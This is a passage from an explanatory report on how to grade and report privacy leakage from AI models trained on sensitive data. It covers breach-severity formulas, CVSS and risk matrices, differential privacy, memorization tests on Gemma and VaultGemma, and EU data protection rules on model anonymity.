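The most obvious factor in severity is how sensitive the information is. Identifiability matters too, because a leaked diagnosis harms a patient only if someone can connect it to them. Details that don't identify anyone on their own may identify someone when combined. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic's room number and a distinctive treatment device. Together, these could narrow the possible patients down to a few people.

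An evaluator also has to consider how likely the leak is, how much effort it takes, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo the damage. Anna can change a leaked phone number but not a leaked diagnosis. The hospital can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Finally, leaking information that is already public is less serious for privacy, but not necessarily for copyright. *Harry Potter* is widely sold, and a model that reproduces nearly all of it may still reduce the author's sales. A severity scale therefore has to specify whose harm it measures. Most existing scales for leaked data measure harm to the people the data describe.

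### Multiply or add?

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, worked with the Greek and German data protection authorities on a formula that combines several of these factors. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) applies to personal data breaches of any kind, such as a stolen laptop or an email sent to the wrong person:

severity = context × ease of identification + circumstances

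The context score runs from 1 to 4. Contact details normally start at 1 and health data at 4, but the source can change the score. A list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it is a supermarket's customer list and 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes. Ease of identification runs from 0.25, when matching the data to a person is extremely difficult, to 1, when it takes no special research. The circumstances add 0.25 if the data reached a known group of people, 0.5 if they reached an unknown number, and another 0.5 if someone acted maliciously. A total below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high.

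The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adapted the formula for breaches of data it holds. Under the ICO's *PDB Assessment Methodology* (2023), staff score each of the three factors from 0 to 2 and add the scores instead of multiplying two of them. A total of 0 to 2 is low, 3 to 4 is medium, and 5 to 6 is high.

Neither organisation designed its formula for AI models, but it is easy to apply them. Suppose anyone can query the model, and nobody has acted maliciously:

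| Leak | ENISA's formula | ICO's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's note from the HIV clinic, with her name and contact details | 4 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, very high | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, high |
| Anna's membership in the HIV clinic's data | 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, high | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, high |
| The same note with nothing that points to Anna | 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, low | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, medium |
| A supermarket customer's name and phone number | 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, low | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, medium |

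Both formulas rank Anna's membership above a word-for-word copy of her note that nobody can trace to her. ENISA's formula multiplies the scores, so a low chance of identification cancels most of the note's sensitivity and puts it level with the supermarket customer's phone number, whereas adding the scores keeps the note above the phone number. The difference matters because the ICO's staff can handle a low-risk breach locally but must tell the data protection officer about a medium one.

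The scores also require judgement. The 3 for membership follows the diabetes pharmacy example, but an assessor could argue for a 4, because being in the clinic's data reveals the diagnosis itself. ENISA warns that its scores are only for use within the formula and don't rank types of data in general.

The formula has two gaps that matter for AI models. It leaves out the number of people affected, although an assessor adds a flag when a breach affects more than 100. It also assumes the breach has already happened, while an evaluator testing a model usually has to judge a leak that may never occur.

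### Two models, four kinds of report

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two models trained on the same patients. An evaluator tests both on 1,000 of those patients. Model A lets an attacker identify 300 of them as members, with almost no false alarms, but reproduces none of their notes. A membership test gets no useful signal from Model B, but the model reproduces three medical notes.

The evaluator could report a pass or a fail, put each model in a tier, combine the results into one weighted score, or give a separate result for each level. The weighted score in this table counts 1 point for each identified member and a chosen number of points for each note:

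| Report | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on membership | Fail | Pass | A |
| Pass/fail on reproduced text | Pass | Fail | B |
| Pass/fail on any leak | Fail | Fail | Neither |
| Tiers by level | Membership | Text | B |
| Microsoft's tiers, confidential data | Moderate | Important | B |
| Weighted score, 50 points per note | 300 | 150 | A |
| Weighted score, 100 points per note | 300 | 300 | Neither |
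| Weighted score, 200 points per note | 300 | 600 | B |
| Separate results | 300 members, 0 notes | No membership signal, 3 notes | The reader decides |

The models tie when each note counts for 100 points. A looks worse at any lower weight and B at any higher one. The evaluator's measurements are the same in every row, so which model looks safer depends only on how the results are reported.

No single weight is right for all data. At a general hospital, membership reveals only that someone was a patient there, and a note with a name on it could easily be more than 100 times as harmful. At the HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis, so a note may be only a few times worse, and model A, which exposes 300 people, is then more dangerous. If the notes don't identify anyone, the weight should be lower still. Gain functions and severity-weighted rates have the same problem, because both require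 someone to put numbers on harm.

With a weighted sum, many small harms can also add up to a large one. Some people would reject that because they think it is worse for three patients to lose their jobs than for any number to be mildly embarrassed. Tsaprazlis and colleagues build a rule of this kind into their score for photographs. They sort private details into four levels, with weights of 330, 30, 5 and 1, chosen so that one detail from a higher level always outweighs any combination from the levels below. The rule avoids trade-offs between levels but gives some odd results. A recognisable face is in the top level, while a full name and a mental health diagnosis are both in the second, so an ordinary portrait scores higher than a medical form with a patient's name and diagnosis. If an evaluator applied the same rule to leakage and put text in the top level, model B would look worse even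 if model A exposed a million people.

Reporting each level separately means nobody has to choose a weight, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If one model leaks less at some levels and no more at the others, it is clearly better. Otherwise the hospital still has to decide which levels matter more. The evaluator can make that easier by reporting the weight at which the ranking changes. If that weight is 100, the hospital only has to decide whether a reproduced note is more or less than 100 times as bad as a revealed membership, rather than choose an exact weight.

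Hu and colleagues give both an overall index and separate rates for AI agents, because they think one number can't fully describe the risk.

### What happened when software security chose one number

Security teams have long used a single score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions about how hard a flaw is to exploit and what damage it allows, and a formula turns the answers into a base score. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas for several versions. In version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, and that exposes data within one system without altering or blocking them, scores

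8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

One part of the CVSS base score measures how easy the attack is. Another measures impact, where a "high" loss of confidentiality has a value of 0.56. With that value the flaw scores 7.5, and with a "low" loss it would score 5.3. The score would be 7.5 whether the flaw exposed every patient's HIV status or every item in a company's price list.

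The CVSS formula looks arbitrary. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Jonathan Spring and others, who objected that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification and ignores consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device. They also found that companies often treat the score as a measure of risk, although the organisation that maintains CVSS states that the score measures only severity.

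Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) later tested the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They asked 12 of the system's maintainers to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the US national database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the closest set of scores consistent with the maintainers' combined opinion. This answers part of the criticism by showing that the strange-looking formula captures what its maintainers believe about severity, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are correct.

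Users may also answer the eight questions inconsistently. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to score the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings. About 85% of the users surveyed considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Choosing a different scoring system can greatly change the ranking. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four systems on 600 security flaws in Microsoft products. After they sorted the scores into bands, no two systems agreed much more often than chance would predict. CVSS put more than half of the flaws in its top three bands out of ten, while a system that predicts whether hackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days put only four flaws in its top three. According to Hellsten and colleagues, only five flaws appeared in the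 top 100 of all four systems.

The four systems can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. CVSS scores severity, two of the others estimate the chance of exploitation, and the fourth recommends how urgently to act. A security team that relies on one of them has decided, perhaps without noticing, which of these matters most. Hellsten and colleagues found similar disagreement in a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and they suggest combining several systems. That may help, but someone still has to decide how much each system counts toward the combined score.

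Existing scales also leave out different factors, which is another reason not to borrow one unchanged for AI leakage:

| Factor | ENISA | CVSS base score | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identifiability | Yes | No | Not separately |
| Probability and effort | No | Effort only | Effort and the attacker's confidence |
| Number of people | Only a flag above 100 | No | No |
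| Reversibility | Partly | No | No |
| Already public | Yes | No | Yes |

### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Tiers require less precision than a score with a decimal point, but they aren't necessarily safer. Organisations often assign them with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Cox (2008) proves in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such tables can give a higher rating to a smaller risk.

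Suppose an evaluator rates the harm of each leak from 0 to 100. The matrix calls a leak "likely" if its probability is at least 50% and "serious" if its harm is at least 50. A leak that is both goes in the high tier, a leak that is one or the other goes in the medium tier, and the rest go in the low tier. The numbers here are invented:

| Leak | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
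| A routine laboratory result | 60% | 10 | 6 | Medium |
| A diagnosis of depression | 45% | 45 | about 20 | Low |
| A full psychiatric history | 10% | 60 | 6 | Medium |

The leak with by far the largest expected harm is the only one in the low tier, because it falls just short of both cut-offs.

This mistake is especially likely when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Cox finds that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Severe leaks from AI models may well be rarer than mild ones, as they were in Tonekaboni and colleagues' tests on patient histories.

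Cox also calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. Better design helps somewhat. *The Risk Matrix*, from the Winton Centre at Cambridge University, describes a version with cells that grow as the risk increases. In a study with members of the public, people using it got 11 out of 18 comparisons right.

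An evaluator who knows the probability and the harm can multiply them and doesn't need a matrix. Evaluators can often measure the probability of extracting a passage, but the harm is a matter of opinion, so it makes sense to report the probability as a number and use tiers only for the harm. Cox accepts some use of matrices, but wants organisations to use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them.

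### Objections to tiers

Two models can be placed in different tiers even when the evidence doesn't show a real difference between them. In the example above, the evaluator tested 1,000 patients and got no notes from model A and three from model B. If the hospital trained both models on 100,000 patients, the best estimate is that B would leak about 300 notes. But a test of 1,000 patients would miss a leak of that size about 5% of the time, so A's zero doesn't rule out a similar problem. The evaluator should report this uncertainty along with the tier. A pass or fail grade would have the same uncertainty because it would be based on the same sample.

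People may also disagree about which tier a leak belongs in, as they have with CVSS. They agree more about what a leak contains. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked people 22 yes-or-no questions about the private details in photographs, pairs of people gave the same answer 87% of the time. Agreement was above 90% for details such as medical and financial information, but much lower for a person's emotional state or lifestyle. If evaluators record what leaked separately from the tier they assign, others can check the facts even if they disagree about the tier.

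Developers may also try to get a better tier without making the model safer. Under ENISA's formula, an otherwise anonymous medical note on a public model scores 2.5 (medium) if identifying the patient is difficult but feasible. If the hospital argues that identification is one step harder, the score drops to 1.5 (low), though the model hasn't changed. A pass/fail test creates the same incentive at its single cut-off. Tiers have more cut-offs to exploit, but developers usually gain less by crossing one. Publishing the numbers behind the grade makes both kinds of manipulation easier to spot.

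More worryingly, developers may treat a low tier as permission to let models leak. Microsoft grades every leak of public training data as Low, which is reasonable for privacy but could lead a developer to ignore a model that reproduces whole novels. One remedy is to attach an action to every tier, including the lowest. Koscinski and colleagues describe the US government's version of the system that recommends how urgently to act. Its four labels are "Track", "Track*", "Attend" and "Act", and even flaws labelled "Track" should be fixed within the normal update schedule.

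Finally, a single tier for a whole model can hide the people most at risk, as the averages did for Knolle and colleagues' medical models. ENISA's method partly avoids this problem for types of data, because an assessor who finds several types in one breach uses the one with the highest context score. Grading a model by its most exposed patient would protect individuals in the same way, but a model that exposes one person would get the same grade as a model that exposes thousands. Reporting how many people fall in each tier is more informative. At the HIV clinic, model A's report could read "300 people high, none very high", and model B's could read "none high, three very high" if the notes include names.

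### What pass/fail does well

A hospital eventually has to decide whether to release its model, and a simple pass/fail rule set in advance leaves less room for a developer to argue that a bad result is acceptable. Such a rule can also take severity into account, which answers the complaint that pass/fail ignores it. For example, under Google's (2023) terms for reporting flaws in its AI products, a report of extracted training data counts only if the data are sensitive and not public.

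The rule still treats every qualifying leak alike, whether it exposes one phone number or the psychiatric histories of a thousand patients. This difference may not affect the immediate decision, since the hospital should withhold the model in either case, but it affects what the hospital does next, because removing one phone number from the training data is much easier than protecting a thousand histories. A developer who cuts the number of exposed patients from 300 to 30 also gets no credit if the model still fails.

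Outsiders with different data or different views about harm can't apply their own rule if the developer publishes only the verdict and keeps the detailed results for internal use, as supporters might suggest. If the developer published "300 members identified, no notes reproduced" instead of just "fail", an HIV clinic planning to train a model in the same way could conclude that the method is too dangerous for its patients, while a general hospital might find it acceptable.

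## Does grading change how developers train and release models?

A hospital that knows what its model leaks can add noise, change the training data, retrain the model or keep it private. In experiments, the level a developer wants to protect can determine how much noise a model needs and whether it stays accurate enough to use. There is much less evidence from real releases. Google has published leakage rates for several of its Gemma models, which anyone can download, but its reports don't describe stopping, delaying or changing a release because of those rates.

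### Starting from the risk instead of ε

Developers often pick ε by convention, for example any value below 10. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that developers instead decide how far the model may raise an attacker's chance of success, then calculate the smallest amount of noise that keeps to that limit.

The paper tested this on a small GPT-2 model that learns to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The risk limit was a gain of 15 percentage points over the baseline, whatever the baseline. An older calculation required so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. The paper's calculation, which uses the f-DP curve, allowed about 20% less noise at the same risk, and accuracy rose to 70%.

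That is a changed training decision, though only in a laboratory, and the improvement came from a more exact calculation rather than from grading. A limit that holds for every baseline also limits membership inference, because it keeps the true positive rate within 15 percentage points of the false positive rate. A developer with a pass/fail rule for membership would therefore have gained just as much from the more exact calculation.

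Grading would matter more if the developer chose one level to protect. Suppose the hospital publishes a single statistic and adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of σ, where σ = 1 is the most that one patient's record can change the statistic. The bound then becomes

highest success = Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + 1/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. To keep every attacker's gain below 15 points, the hospital needs a σ of about 2.6. If it worries only about a phone number that an attacker would otherwise guess once in a billion tries, a σ of 0.2 keeps the attacker's chance below 16%. That is one-thirteenth of the noise, but a membership test could then be right more than 99% of the time.

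The hospital would also have to decide whose guess to use as the baseline. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, where medical data include HIV status, a "marketer" who targets nobody in particular can guess only from how common HIV is, while a "journalist" can first look up a patient's age and background. The researchers leave rules for choosing between attackers to future work, but suggest using the limit that holds for every baseline when the stakes are high, such as when a developer releases a model to the public.

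Too much noise can do more harm than a lower accuracy score suggests. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, 124 of them on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the original model to know. They then asked it for an article on each of these topics and checked the claims against the real one. Without differential privacy, the real article supported 37.7% of the claims. The share was 33.8% at ε = 16, a drop that could be due to chance, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never trained on the articles, scored 32.9%.

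The model with the strictest guarantee had therefore learned little or nothing about these topics, but it still wrote articles about them. A hospital that adds more noise than it needs could end up with a model that invents diagnoses, which may hurt patients more than the leak it was trying to prevent.

### Protecting the images but not the membership

The strongest case for choosing noise by level comes from medical imaging. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, compared three attackers:

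- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a method that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and must tell which has happened.
- The realistic attacker knows the size of the images but nothing about their contents.

For the first two, Ziller and colleagues calculated the highest possible success rate. For the third, they ran a real attack. In their scenario, several hospitals train a model together, and a dishonest central server can choose the model's design and settings so that each hospital's update reveals the image it was computed from. They counted an image as rebuilt if its similarity to the original was above 80%.

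These are the results for 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, where the model had to decide which patients needed immediate treatment. The diagnostic score is 0% for random answers and 100% for perfect ones:

| ε | Diagnostic score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Rebuilt by the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
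| 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ε of 1 billion allows any outcome to become e^1,000,000,000 times as likely, so the mathematical guarantee is worthless. The small amount of noise still stopped the attack completely, and the model was as accurate as one without noise.

The choice of privacy guarantee matters most for small datasets. A model trained on only 131 liver scans scored 1% at outlining tumours under a strict guarantee (ε = 1) and 5.6% at ε = 20, compared with about 30% at ε = 1 billion and 28% without noise. On a collection of 1.3 million scans, the strict guarantee lowered performance much less, with a diagnostic score of 65% at ε = 1 and 72% without noise.

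A clinic that only needs to prevent the reconstruction of its images could therefore choose an enormous ε without losing accuracy. If it had to hide who its patients are, it would need a small ε, and with 10,000 photographs it might not get a usable model. In this case, whether the project is feasible depends on which level of leakage the developer wants to prevent.

Ziller and colleagues measured only reconstruction, and they accept that smaller values of ε remain relevant where a developer has to prevent membership inference. They consider membership inference a minor threat because the attacker must already have the image. Treating it as minor is reasonable for a general hospital but not for the HIV clinic.

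Even for reconstruction, the zeros come from only one kind of attack. Ziller and colleagues warn that later attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits, and that their results do not justify choosing ε arbitrarily. When the noise was very weak, at an ε of 10¹⁵, the attack recovered 39% of the liver scans almost perfectly. For the 1.3 million scans, the guarantee covers each image rather than each patient, and some patients contributed several images.

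"Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging" concludes that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent. Its results support adding a little noise when this doesn't hurt the model's performance, but a hospital shouldn't tell its patients that an ε of 1 billion guarantees their privacy.

### What Google publishes about Gemma

Without a privacy guarantee, a developer has to measure what its model reproduces. Google had published memorization rates for several earlier models, and Meta had done so for Llama 3. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2025) took a large sample of training passages spread evenly across sources. The team gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with those in the original. A perfect match counted as exact memorization, and a match within an edit distance of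 10%, or five tokens, as approximate memorization.

The Gemma 3 models memorized less than all the earlier Gemma and Gemini models in the comparison. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed about 96% of the copying. Cooper and colleagues found a much smaller gap for OLMo 2 32B, where allowing five edits raised the greedy rate less than threefold. The samples differ, but a developer can't work out one rate from the other. A company can also use the gap to see how much a filter for exact copies would miss.

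The team then scanned the memorized outputs for personal information with a Google tool that sorts its findings into low, medium and high severity. The tool flags anything that looks personal, whatever the context, so it raises many false alarms. It found no personal information in the memorized outputs of any Gemma 3 model.

This is good evidence that the models rarely recite long passages with personal details in them, but weaker evidence about short details. If a model gave someone's phone number correctly and then departed from the original text, the output would not count as memorized, so the scan would not include it. Maricato's test in *Leak It* looked for this kind of leak and found many in older models.

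The severity classes did not affect the published rate, because the team counted text as personal if the tool gave it any of the three grades. An office address would have counted the same as a passport number.

The report also gives no memorization rate above which Google would have withheld Gemma 3. The team writes that it shares models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but doesn't explain whether or how the leakage results affected that judgement.

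Google published less about leakage from Gemma 4 than from Gemma 3. *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026, contains no exact or approximate memorization rates and no count of personal details in the models' output. Google says it filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of recitation. It advises developers who build on the models to follow local privacy law and use privacy-preserving techniques. Google may have run the old tests without publishing the results, but the report doesn't show whether Gemma 4 leaks more or less than Gemma 3, so a hospital choosing between them on that basis would have to run the tests itself.

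### Why VaultGemma passed one test and failed another

Google has also released a model with a formal privacy guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same data mixture as Gemma 2. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion.

The team ran the Gemma 3 memorization test on VaultGemma, using about a million training passages. They found no exact or approximate memorization, though every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

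Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, got a different answer with a similar method. They also used prompts and continuations of 50 tokens, but they chose the passages most likely to leak. Each of their 14,460 passages appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its opening had only one continuation there. They left out passages that merely repeated themselves. These are the shares that each model reproduced on its first try:

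| Model | Exact | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five tries for each passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%.

Both results can be right because they describe different text. Most passages in a random sample are probably rare, and models seldom memorize rare passages. If a million random passages contain no memorized ones, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. But VaultGemma's training data contain 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so almost 400,000 passages could be memorized at that rate.

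The guarantee doesn't rule them out either. Sinha and colleagues state that if a sequence occurs twice, each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. For a passage that occurs in k sequences, the standard formula limits the chance that the model reproduces it to

e^(kε) · baseline + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If the model would almost never produce the passage without training on it, only the second term matters. With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the limits are:

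| Copies in the training data | Highest chance of reproduction |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | about 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | about 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | about 0.8% |
| 12 | about 46% |
| 13 or more | no limit |

The protection is excellent for a passage that occurs once, but it is gone by the time the passage occurs a dozen times. A more exact calculation would probably show that the protection covers more copies, though still a limited number.

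Diwan and colleagues counted five copies in the Pile, which would not be enough to explain what they found. But VaultGemma's training data are not public, and text that occurs five times in the Pile may occur far more often in a collection many times larger. Google's sampling also added copies, because the team could draw the same document up to seven times.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a slightly altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact copy. Such near-copies are common in training data, and the usual methods for removing duplicates miss them. A developer who deletes only exact duplicates therefore can't assume that each remaining passage is unique.

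Some of the 7.6% may not be memorization. Diwan and colleagues didn't run the same test on text from outside the training data, which would show how often VaultGemma completes a passage by ordinary prediction. In a similar test by Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages without having trained on the Pile. But prediction can't explain at least one case, in which VaultGemma produced the second half of a long, random-looking code used to check files. No model could work that out from the first half.

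VaultGemma's exact memorization rate is about 30% lower than Gemma 2's, but VaultGemma also has half as many parameters, and smaller models usually memorize less. Llama 3.2 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. Differential privacy probably caused part of the difference, but the experiment can't show how much.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details, with prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two of the 200 answers contained details that matched a real person. They don't treat this as evidence of memorization, since the model may have combined a common name with a real employer by chance.

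A hospital that was told only that a model had "no detectable memorization" could easily choose the wrong protection. VaultGemma's kind of guarantee protects a secret that occurs once much better than a phone number at the top of every letter to a patient. Reporting the extraction rate by how often the text appears in the training data would show this difference, and might lead the hospital to merge each patient's files before training or remove the letterheads.

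The guarantee also greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Ramesh and colleagues found that it produced more false statements than Gemma models without the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier and released it mainly to help other researchers. Google's report on Gemma 4, published ten months later, doesn't mention differential privacy.

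Memorization fell from one ordinary Gemma generation to the next. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to changes in the models' design and training, but they don't say whether Google made any of those changes because of a leakage result.

### Screening models of patient histories

Researchers have designed leakage tests for health-record models with the release decision in mind. The six tests by Tonekaboni and colleagues are meant to find vulnerable patients before a developer publishes a model, and most of them point to a next step:

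| Test | What it checks | What a bad result calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely the model continues a patient's real history | A look at whether the matching entries are sensitive |
| Sensitivity | Whether the model produces a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt left out | The perturbation test |
| Probing | Whether a classifier can read a diagnosis from the model's internal summary of a patient | Removing that information before release |
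| Membership | Whether training patients stand out from others | A check of whether the prompt singles out one person |
| Perturbation | Whether the diagnosis disappears when the tester changes a personal detail, such as age | Safeguards for that patient |
| Subgroup | Whether patients with rare conditions, or those over 85, are more exposed | Extra caution, because they are easier to identify |

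The tests also vary how much the attacker knows. When the prompt contained only a patient's basic details, such as age, EHRMamba2 never produced a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. When the prompt contained the first 50 codes of a patient's record, the model exceeded 30% for 387 prompts: 23 for infectious diseases, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental health. The predictions were correct for 41%, 58% and 72% of them, respectively.

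A pass/fail test would end there, and the model would fail. Under the graded procedure, the developer also checks which of the 387 depend on one patient's record. Tonekaboni and colleagues demonstrate this check on two flagged patients, one with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse. When they changed the age in each prompt, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern rather than memorized one person's record. A developer might then keep a model that would have failed the pass/fail test.

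The perturbation test can mislead because a diagnosis may depend on age for good medical reasons. For example, the model was less likely to predict alcohol abuse for older patients, and a sharp change like that could look like memorization. Comparing training patients with held-out ones is more reliable. Stibbe and colleagues did this on similar hospital data, giving their model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and having it predict the next 100. With the longest prompts, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for held-out ones.

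Their experiment with random labels could also help a hospital decide when to stop training. The AUC for recovering a patient's label was 0.512 when the model had made half of its eventual progress, 0.549 when the model was at its best, and 0.548 after another 180,000 training steps. Stopping at the halfway point would have prevented most of this faint memorization, but the model would have been much worse. Training past the best point did not increase memorization, though the researchers want to test longer runs with other settings. The method takes a lot of compute because the hospital has to train a second model with the labels added, and the result applies only indirectly to the model it plans to release.

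Neither group reports that a hospital or company withheld, repaired or released a model because of these tests. Both worked with MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed, so no hospital's decision depended on the results.

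## Do regulators and courts ask for grades or for a yes or no?

Regulators and courts usually have to answer yes or no, for example on whether data protection law applies to the hospital's model or whether a model contains an illegal copy of a novel. But they reach these answers by asking how likely a leak is, how much effort it takes and how much information it reveals. A graded evaluation can provide those facts.

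### When does a model count as anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about people whom someone can identify, and leaves anonymous information alone. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it doesn't, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

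- Someone extracts personal data about a person in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The opinion requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. It gives no number for "insignificant". Knolle and colleagues' medical models would be hard to defend on this test because the attack exposed a few patients almost completely, even though it did little better than guessing overall. A hospital that wants to call its model anonymous should therefore report results for its most exposed patients.

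Authorities must also consider how much time and money an attacker would need, what else the attacker might know, and who can use the model. Suppose a prompt that anyone could think of makes the hospital's model produce Anna Brandt's phone number once in a million tries. If 10,000 outsiders each try it 100 times, the chance that at least one sees her number is about 63%. If only 50 employees can use the model and each tries 100 times, the chance is about 0.5%. The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one, but it also wants authorities to consider what happens if an internal model gets out.

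The test does not depend on how severe the leak is. A leaked phone number defeats a claim of anonymity just as a leaked HIV diagnosis does, while a doctor's note that nobody can connect to a patient may not.

Severity matters at the next stage. If the model isn't anonymous, the hospital can still use it but needs a legal basis. One possible basis is a "legitimate interest", which the hospital has to weigh against its patients' interests, taking into account the nature of the data and the possible consequences. Health data also face stricter rules. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and according to the EDPB even unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful, so a developer has a lot to gain from a finding that its model is anonymous.

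### Singling out, linking and inferring

The opinion builds on an older test for datasets, which the EDPB's predecessor set out in 2014. It asks whether someone can do any of three things:

- **Singling out** means isolating one person's record, for example because only one patient is 48 and takes a certain medicine.
- **Linking** means connecting two records about the same person, such as Anna's hospital file and her pharmacy file.
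- **Inference** means working out an unknown fact about someone from other facts, such as Anna's depression from her medicines.

If no one can isolate a person's record, link records or infer information about a person, an authority can treat the data as anonymous. If any of these is possible, the authority has to examine the risk of identification thoroughly. The EDPB expects most models to need this examination. Models don't usually contain separate records that someone could isolate or link, but attackers can still infer information from a model, including whether particular data was used to train it.

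The three criteria don't correspond neatly to the four levels of leakage. Inference covers both attributes and membership, and a reproduced note might single out Anna or nobody, depending on what it contains.

Inference is also the hardest of the three to apply to a model. In Stibbe and colleagues' experiment, the model produced a depression diagnosis about as often for held-out patients as for patients in the training data. The opinion's main test concerns people whose data the developer used, which suggests that such guesses shouldn't count against the model. But the opinion also says that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate because they were inferred statistically, and it doesn't tell authorities to subtract the success rate for held-out patients. The hospital would be wise to report the attack's success with and without each patient's record in the training data and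 let the authority decide how to compare them.

The EDPB does ask for much of what a graded report would contain. It wants developers to document who tested the model, when and how they tested it, what the results were, and how likely re-identification is. It lists several kinds of attack to test, including membership inference, attribute inference and regurgitation, and warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that attack. A developer who can't back up a claim of anonymity may have broken the GDPR's accountability rules, regardless of how much the model leaks.

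The line between personal and anonymous data has moved since the opinion. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The case did not involve AI models, but under the same reasoning the hospital's model could be personal data for the hospital and not for a company that cannot identify the patients. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Data protection authorities objected that the change would narrow the law too far. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, anyone reporting a leakage test will have to state what the recipient of the model already knows, because the same output could identify Anna to one company and not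 to another.

### Three steps after a breach

The GDPR's rules on data breaches already work by grades. A breach is a security failure that leads, for example, to the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. What an organisation has to do depends on the likely effect on people:

| Likely effect | Record the breach | Notify the authority | Tell the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Yes | No | No |
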